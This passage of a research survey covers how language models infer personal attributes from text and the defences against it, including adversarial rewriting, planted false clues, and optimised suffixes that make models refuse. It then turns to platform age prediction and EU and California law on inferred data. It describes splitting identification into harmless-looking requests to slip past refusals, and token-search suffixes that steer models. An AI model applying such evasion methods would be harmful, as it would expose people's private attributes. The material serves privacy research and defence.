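*DAIQ* (2025) tested whether models infer a user's demographics from the questions the user asks. Most did so by default, and instructing them to abstain sharply reduced these inferences. A company could add such an instruction to its own chatbot, but an attacker would leave it out.

Even a model that follows a privacy instruction may reveal a lot about a person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had answered public questions on Reddit, and asked models with web search to name the people. A privacy instruction cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the replies that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, and 58% of those replies still described the person's distinguishing details.

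Refusals are also hard to limit to harmful requests. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) suggests that they might help somewhat against identification, but notes that many of the steps in identifying someone resemble ordinary requests, such as summarising a profile. An attacker could send those steps separately.

### Rewriting guided by an attacker

A language model's ability to find clues about a writer is also useful for removing them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model infer a writer's attributes from a text and explain how it did so. Another model rewrote the passages behind those inferences, and the first model tried again on the new version. This repeated until the first model could infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds had passed.

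In a test on 426 of the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 both rewrote the comments and acted as the attacker, trying to infer the writers' personal attributes. It inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after Azure's masking, 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6% after five. Two rounds of rewriting that used the attacker's explanations protected people better than five rounds without them.

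The rewritten texts were also more pleasant to read. In a study, 50 participants rated 93% of them usable in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked texts.

The method hides precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 correctly inferred a writer's city in 1.3% of cases and the country in 46.1%. Clues to a country can appear throughout a person's writing, which makes them harder to remove than a mention of a street or a stadium.

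Sex poses a similar problem. In some cases the rewriting removed every reference to a woman's sex but left the topic, such as which shade of lipstick she liked, and GPT-4 still guessed her sex correctly. Whether she counts as anonymous depends on whether the defence is meant only to remove such references or also to prevent guesses from the topic. Those guesses will usually be right, much like guesses based only on knowing that most of a person's friends belong to one group.

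Using a company's model to anonymise a draft means sending the company the original. BlurMe had a similar problem, because it had to know a user's gender in order to hide it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, avoided sending the draft to a company by training an eight-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on the user's own device. The model rewrites a text, tries to infer the writer's personal attributes from the new version, and then rewrites it again.

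Rewarding the defending model whenever the attacker guessed wrong taught it to disguise a clue just well enough to fool the weak attacker used in training, and a stronger attacker could still recover the clue. Penalising any confident guess, right or wrong, gave better results because the model had to delete the clue.

The table shows how often a strong attacker was right about 500 SynthPAI texts whose clues were mostly indirect. The adversarial rewriting used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the GRASP column shows results for GRASP's most private setting. The last row gives a model's rating of how much of the original meaning survived.

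| Attribute | Original | Azure masking | Adversarial rewriting | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 91% | 87% | 72% | 53% |
| Gender | 100% | 84% | 57% | 50% |
| Location | 89% | 80% | 22% | 21% |
| Occupation | 62% | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| All eight attributes | 78% | 73% | 45% | 33% |
| Meaning kept (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Age was the hardest of these attributes to hide. Gender was guessed correctly almost as often, at 57%, but guessing at random would be right about half the time. Gender was therefore close to fully protected if the texts came equally from men and women. The gender figures seem to come from only about 42 texts.

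Other tests of adversarial rewriting found much weaker protection for gender. In Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, rewriting reduced the attacker's accuracy on gender from 89% to 94% before rewriting to 75% to 76% after it.

Shen and colleagues were mainly concerned that rewriting destroys meaning. Someone asking other new mothers for advice cannot hide that she is a woman without ruining the question. Their method, IntentAnony, first works out what the text is for, such as sharing information or talking about oneself. It then lists the clues to each attribute and limits how much of each attribute may show, depending on the purpose. Finally, it rewrites the clues that are not needed for that purpose.

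IntentAnony kept far more of the original text. Its overall usefulness rating was 0.92 on both datasets, against 0.79 and 0.72 for adversarial rewriting with the same model. On one dataset it protected privacy at least as well, with the attacker right 35.3% of the time, against 36.5% after adversarial rewriting. On the other it protected privacy less well, with the attacker right 41.0% of the time against 33.4%, as one would expect from a method that deliberately leaves some clues in place.

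### Planting false clues

A writer can add a misleading clue instead of removing a real one. In *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024), a model rewrites the text to suggest a false value for the attribute, such as a low income for someone on a middle income. An attacker model then guesses the attribute, and the rewriting stops as soon as the guess is wrong. This took 1.3 rounds on average, against 1.9 for adversarial rewriting. But IncogniText changed more of the wording, as its rewrites of synthetic conversations scored 80.7 out of 100 for overlap with the original text, against 87.9 for adversarial rewriting.

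One defence cut an attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2% on 525 synthetic conversations, and from 73.0% to 12.8% on 196 real Reddit posts in which people had disclosed something about themselves. Adversarial rewriting left accuracy at 43.2% on the synthetic conversations.

The 7.2% is probably too favourable. Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, was both the rewriter and the attacker, so it probably missed the same clues in both roles. When other models did the rewriting, the attacker was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time. That is still much better than adversarial rewriting, but a far stronger attacker may be harder to fool.

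Wen and Li tested false details against stronger attackers, though these tried to name a person rather than infer an attribute. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy. But several reasoning models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the person. Attackers may likewise discount one false clue in a long history of true ones.

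People who read the post will believe the false clue too, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure. The model that rated IncogniText's rewrites gave them lower scores for inventing facts, and Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants those inventions. Their reply is reasonable for an anonymous comment about rent, but much less so for a request for medical advice in which the writer's age matters.

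### Text that makes a model decline

Models rarely refuse to infer personal attributes from posts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make them refuse by adding a short suffix to the end of a post, without changing the post itself. The method starts from a hand-written phrase and repeatedly swaps a few tokens (words or pieces of words) for random ones, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". Once that is likely enough, it searches for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize".

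On four open models, the suffix cut accuracy from 50–57% to 0–6.5%. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would be right 13–18% of the time. A suffix found for one model often worked on others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 tended to answer even after it had begun to refuse, so Yan and colleagues built a different suffix that steered it to a wrong answer, which cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

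The search uses the probabilities a model gives to each possible word, so it does not work directly on closed models such as GPT-4o. For those models, Yan and colleagues used a refined form of adversarial rewriting, which reduced accuracy from around 70% to between 24% and 34% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one open model, rewriting alone cut accuracy for location from 74% to 7%, but for gender only from 79% to 53%. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that rewriting can't protect attributes with few possible values. But 53% is about what guessing would give, so the result could equally mean that rewriting had done nearly all that any defence can.

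The suffix is more obviously weak because it is a string of odd text at the end of a post, and an attacker who knows about the trick can delete it before asking the question. It is a good defence mainly against someone who feeds millions of posts to one open model without looking at them.

### What people manage unaided

All these methods depend on a person using a tool. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested how 240 US adults managed without one. Each participant read four short SynthPAI texts and rated how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes from them. Only one attribute could actually be inferred from each text.

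On average, participants recognised the inferable attribute 48% of the time, against 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. 8% of participants got all four right, and 14% missed all four. They also saw risks that weren't there. Neither frequent chatbot use nor education helped.

Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute was inferable and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% when given the same information and a simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details and replaces or generalises them, succeeded with 24% or 12% of the texts in which it found anything to change, depending on the setting.

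The 28% is a generous estimate of what people could do alone, because outside the study nobody tells them which attribute to hide. If people recognised the risk 48% of the time and then succeeded with 28% of their rewrites, they would protect themselves in about 13% of cases. This assumes the two skills are independent, which they may not be.

A common mistake was to reword a clue without removing it. In one text, a taxi driver said that people respected him for driving them around. A participant changed this to giving people rides, which still suggested his job. ChatGPT disguised the job by removing the driving. But it failed to disguise a ghost story about a palace in Munich, which it called only a famous palace. A participant succeeded by removing the palace and the executed monarch from the story.

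Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the rewrites more closely. About 60% used paraphrasing, which worked 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, making it more general 67%, and making it ambiguous 71%. The researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these rates are too high for rewrites in general. The 71% figure is also based on only about 14 texts, but paraphrasing clearly did worst.

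### Which defences match

Masking identifiers in text, like hiding a profile field, fails because it removes the statement of a fact but leaves the evidence for it. Of the findings about defences, this one carries over most directly from friend lists to text. Dey and colleagues could still estimate New Yorkers' ages after Facebook had hidden their birth years, and GPT-4 could still infer two thirds of the labelled attributes after masking.

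Removing friends corresponds to deleting or rewriting posts, and in both cases the remaining evidence can reveal the same attribute. PrivAware had to remove a large share of a user's friends before it could infer nothing, and deleting a Reddit user's most revealing posts usually left enough for GraphProfiler to make its inferences. Users give up much less by rewriting a comment than by removing a friend, because they keep the comment. A round of rewriting with GPT-4 cost Staab and colleagues less than 3.5 cents per comment.

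False clues work much like AttriGuard's altered app ratings, since both assume that a change that fools one model will fool another. But AttriGuard chooses its target at random and sometimes leaves the attacker's guess alone, which brings accuracy down to the baseline. IncogniText always points away from the truth, so if an attribute has only two values, an attacker who recognised the method could reverse every guess, as with the Facebook profiles that all altered their interests to hide gender. IncogniText would be safer if it sometimes suggested the true value.

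Defences for text may hold up better when many people use the same one. False signals on Facebook lost much of their effect once 20% of users sent them, because the attacker's classifier learned from the altered profiles. A language model can infer traits from posts without training on them, so only a later model trained on those posts would learn from the false clues in them.

Adding noise has worked badly for text. Frikha and colleagues tested a rewriting method based on differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ set to 1,000 and to 2,500. Setting it to 1,000 reduced the attacker's accuracy to 27.8% but made the text nearly useless, while 2,500 preserved the text but left accuracy at 62.5%. Neither setting gives a meaningful privacy guarantee, since even $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ allows one person's text to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{1000}$.

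Hiding a friend list has no good counterpart for text, because people usually publish posts so that others can read them. A writer can limit a post to friends, but then gives up the public conversation. Rewriting a post does have the advantage that it can't be undone by reverse lookup, which finds a hidden friendship on the other person's list. Old posts are still a problem, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, deleting them doesn't remove them from models that have already trained on them. The writer can't control those copies, just as a user can't control what appears on a friend's list.

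Refusals have no counterpart among the friend-list defences, because LINK only adds up weights and has no mechanism for refusing a request. They can affect only an attacker who uses a model trained to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

### What friends write

A person who rewrites every post perfectly is still exposed by other people's posts. Jurgens and colleagues found that messages sent to a Twitter user predicted the user's gender better than the user's own tweets did. Masking, rewriting, false clues and suffixes all work on the text a user is about to post, so none of them changes a friend's birthday message.

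Friends could run the same tools on their own messages, but the tools mostly protect the author. Frikha and colleagues tested on real Reddit posts in which people disclosed something about themselves, and dropped posts about somebody else. Oh and colleagues measured how well adversarial rewriting that concentrates on one person protects the other people in a text. In court judgments, rewriting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 protected 47% of the facts about the applicant but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the document.

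The pattern reversed in short online posts, where the people mentioned were better protected than the author. These posts were synthetic and mostly about the author's own life, so changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" protected Lisa as well as the author. A post about a friend is more like the court judgments, because the friend's details may have nothing to do with the author's.

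The simplest remedy is to mask everyone's details instead of trying to protect one person. When GPT-4.1 did this to court judgments, it protected 67% of the facts, compared with 36% when it rewrote them to protect the applicant. But a friend who writes about someone would still have to choose to use the tool, just as Facebook users who hid their friend lists depended on their friends to hide theirs too.

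AI assistants that post on someone's behalf can also expose other people's information. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants protect this information while carrying out a user's request. In one scenario, the user's photo shows two friends at a private party, and sharing it would reveal that they were there.

A model's refusal is the only one of these defences that could cover what friends write, because it depends on the question, not on who wrote the text. But an attacker can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Platforms could instead adapt the rule that Thomas and colleagues proposed for Facebook in 2010, which shows an item to a viewer only if everyone mentioned in it accepts that viewer. That would work for a post that tags people, but if a post says only that the author's little sister has turned sixteen, the platform would have to infer who the sister is before it could stop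 others from doing so.

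## Age checks and the law on inferred attributes, 2018 to 2026

Age is one hidden attribute that large platforms already infer openly. They ask for a birth date at sign-up, but teenagers often give a false one, so companies that want to keep minors away from some features estimate age from other information about the account.

### Meta and the birthday message

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses friends' birthday wishes as evidence of a user's age. Diwanji (2021), then its vice president of youth products, explained in *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?* that Meta trained its system partly on these messages and the ages written in them, such as "Happy 21st Bday!". Meta also applied the age a person gave on Facebook to any linked Instagram account. A friend's birthday message can still reveal the age of someone who lied to both services.

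A birthday wish states the user's age, so Meta can use it without assuming that friends resemble one another, but some of Meta's other signals rely on resemblance. Meta (2022) described a classifier that sorts users into adults and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its signals include when a person created the account and how they interact with other profiles and content. Interactions are useful because people of the same age tend to interact with some content in similar ways. According to Fortune (2026), Instagram also uses who a user's friends are and what time of day they log in.

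Meta has since extended its age checks to more of the user's own material. *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that looks for birthday celebrations and school grades in posts, comments, biographies and captions, and for visual signs of age in photos and videos. Meta corrected this announcement in July 2026 to clarify that the software uses no biometric data and doesn't identify the people in a photo.

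To test the 2022 classifier, Meta had staff read birthday posts with identifying details removed and label each author as an adult or a teenager. It compared these labels with the classifier's predictions in each country but gave no error rate. The labels cover only people who post about birthdays, who may be easier to classify than people who post very little, although Meta considers its test data representative of its users.

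Without an error rate, it is hard to tell how many adults the system wrongly flags. Suppose 5% of the accounts with an adult birthday belong to teenagers, and a classifier flags 90% of those teenagers and 2% of the adults. Out of 1,000 accounts, it would flag 45 teenagers and 19 adults, so about three in ten of the people flagged would be adults. By May 2026 Meta had moved millions of accounts into its restricted Teen Accounts in four countries and was extending the system to the EU and Brazil.

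The effect of a mistake depends on the age Meta suspects. If it thinks a user is under 13, it deactivates the account, then deletes it unless the user proves their age. If it thinks a user is a teenager, it restricts the account. Anyone who tries to change a birthday from under 18 to over 18 must show an ID or let Yoti, an age-estimation company, judge their age from their face.

### ChatGPT and the conversation

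OpenAI began to predict the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. The company's later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. Neither page mentions evidence from other people. Fortune reports that YouTube's system also uses a person's own activity, separating adults from minors by what they have watched.

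When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the restrictions for minors. This favours safety but can restrict adults too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who complained to the technology press, including one who threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI has published no error rate.

An adult whom ChatGPT treats as a minor can verify their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or sometimes both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. People can also object by email, but the reliable way to stop the predictions is to disclose their age.

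### Friends against conversations

Twitter studies that compared the two kinds of evidence on the same people disagree about which is better. Al Zamal and colleagues got better results from friends' data alone than from users' own, whereas Jurgens and colleagues estimated age more accurately from the tweets a person wrote than from the tweets they received. Neither study used conversations with a chatbot. Both kinds of estimate would probably be unreliable for users near 18, where accuracy matters most, because typical errors in the earlier research were between four and five years, whether the estimates came from friends' ages or a person's own tweets. An error of four years doesn't matter for a user of 40, but it can make a 17-year-old appear to be 21.

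Friends are good evidence about schoolchildren's ages, but the friends' stated ages would be misleading if a whole class gave false birth dates at sign-up. Birthday messages help correct this, because children have little reason to lie to their friends about their age.

Inferring age from conversations avoids that problem but has others. A question about algebra homework could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. A teenager who knows about the system can also change what they ask about or the time of day they ask, whereas a teenager on Instagram would have to persuade friends not to congratulate them. Similarly, if the players on a youth team make their adult coach's account look like a teenager's, the coach can't correct that by posting differently.

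### When an inference is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That includes information a company infers, so Meta's estimate of a user's age is personal data even if it is wrong. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* reports that the UK's data protection regulator classes such estimates as profiling.

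Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, also called sensitive data. Unless an exception applies, it prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, along with data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list includes ethnicity but not age or gender.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, extended this protection to facts that someone could deduce. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, for publication online. The Court decided that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, and that such data deserve the same protection as a direct statement. The MIT students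 had made a similar inference from Facebook friends, but this one relied on a single tie to another person.

In C-252/21 (2023), Meta challenged a decision by Germany's competition authority that restricted the company from combining Facebook accounts with records of what users did on other websites and apps. The Court held that collecting data about visits to sites connected with a sensitive category can itself count as processing sensitive data. This applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company wanted to learn it, and whether it concerns a member of the network or someone else, so the rule also covers shadow profiles.

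By the same reasoning, a company that used GPT-5 to guess its users' ethnicity would be processing sensitive data about the Hispanic users the model misclassified as white.

The Court did not specify how reliable a deduction has to be. A partner's name is close to conclusive about sexual orientation, but a friend list may be nearly conclusive or almost worthless, depending on the attribute. If data became sensitive whenever they shifted the odds slightly, every list of names would be sensitive. CIPL, a privacy think tank with corporate members, raises roughly this objection in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), arguing that reading the category of sensitive data too broadly diverts companies' limited resources from the risks that matter to people.

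### When the evidence comes from a friend

The GDPR gives people rights over inferences made about them, even if the evidence came from someone else. If a platform estimates Sam's age from a friend's birthday message, Sam can ask to see the estimate or have it corrected, and can object to its use. The friend also has rights over the message, because it reveals things about the friend too.

Consent must come from the person the data is about, so one adult can't consent for another. A friend who accepts a platform's terms and uploads an address book hasn't consented for the people in it. But this gives Sam only limited protection, because a company can process ordinary personal data without consent if it has another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. A company could argue that keeping children off an adult service qualifies.

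The rules are stricter for ethnicity. A company would usually need Sam's explicit consent, or would have to show that Sam had clearly made the fact public. Ten friends displaying their own ethnicity would not count as Sam making it public.

Sam also has to find out that the inference exists. A company that gets someone's personal data from another person must normally tell them, unless that would take disproportionate effort, and it may have no way to contact a non-member. If Sam asks for a copy of the data, the company can withhold parts whose disclosure would harm the friend's rights. Even if Sam objects successfully, the friend's messages and ties remain, so another company, or an agent that writes dossiers, could make the same inference again. The GDPR gives rights to individuals, which fits poorly with the finding that privacy on social networks is collective.

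### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to removing the protection for inferred facts. It was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) explains that a leaked draft would have kept the stronger protection only for data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a post containing the words "I am Muslim" would still have had that protection, but a pattern of visits to a health clinic would not.

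The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, illustrated the change with a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. If the company inferred an illness from an employee's lunchtime visit to a clinic, that inference would have lost its special protection, and the company could have used it in promotion decisions. The same would have applied to an ethnicity inferred from a friend list, or by a language model from someone's posts.

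The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was "quite relieved", as Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

Another part of the proposal would let sensitive data remain in AI systems where removing them would take disproportionate effort. The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that this weakens protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data. The change could also affect people whose friends have written about them, since those posts may be in a model's training data.

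The other part would change the definition of personal data. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, data would count as personal for an organisation only if it could identify the person by means it was likely to use. A company holding pseudonymous posts could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. That argument is weaker now that language models can sometimes match pseudonymous accounts to real people cheaply.

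The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the new definition in its October 2026 negotiating position. It accepted the use of sensitive data for training AI, with new safeguards, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after the European Parliament settles its position. Its members presented a first draft report in July, but by early December a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the Parliament's talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The GDPR's existing definitions therefore still apply, as do the two rulings.

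### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, wherever the underlying information came from. An age estimated from friends' messages should therefore count as personal information if it forms part of such a profile.

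The source matters when someone wants the information deleted. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which would not include a message from a friend. Californians can still ask a business to correct inaccurate information about them, a right that voters added in 2020, but a correction does not help someone who wants to hide their age.

The law also does not protect some information that friends pass on. If Sam tells a friend something without restricting it to a particular audience, and the friend makes it available, it can count as public. A birthday could easily qualify. But by the attorney general's reasoning, what a business infers from public information can still be personal information, even though the public information is not.

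Consent plays a smaller part in California law than in EU law. In most cases a California business can collect information without asking first, though a person can tell it to stop selling or sharing that information, or to limit its use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. Each person's choice applies only to their own information. Neither law lets one person consent for another adult, but neither requires a company to ask everyone whose attributes a friend's data might reveal.

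### Which inferences users accept

Legal rights don't show which inferences bother people. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Participants exported their chat histories, and a program used a language model to extract facts from their messages and infer things they had not stated. For example, a request for help with a sick note might suggest that someone feels pressure to work while ill.

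The 18 participants rated 215 inferences, about twelve each. They chose half, and the program chose the rest by picking the ones it scored as most sensitive. They considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. They reported more curiosity than distress, although 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. Average comfort was 1.7 for these, against 3.2 for intrusive inferences that people expected. When the inference was surprising, participants objected more to how the system could have made it than to the inference itself. This is a problem for inferences from friend lists and indirect clues in posts, because hardly anyone expects them.

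Participants found 15 inferences accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records that concerned a participant's gender identity. Another 22 were uncomfortable and wrong. In some of these cases, the system had treated pasted text, such as a job description, as facts about the user. It also drew conclusions from messages that someone else had typed into a shared account.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table gives average comfort with three uses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

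| Who would use the inference, and for what | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Many participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with advertisers. This is close to the GDPR's idea of consent. It would also explain why someone might accept OpenAI's guess about their age but object if the company shared it. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict accurate ones and let others expire, and some wanted to approve each transfer to a third party.

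The sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and people who feared the results most may not have volunteered. The inferences came from the researchers' program and may differ from a company's. Monteiro and colleagues give no separate ratings for age, gender or ethnicity, which they would have grouped with other facts under identity.

Participants most wanted to restrict inferences about relationships. An inference about a marriage or a difficult parent also describes a second person, who had not uploaded a chat history and whom Monteiro and colleagues did not ask.
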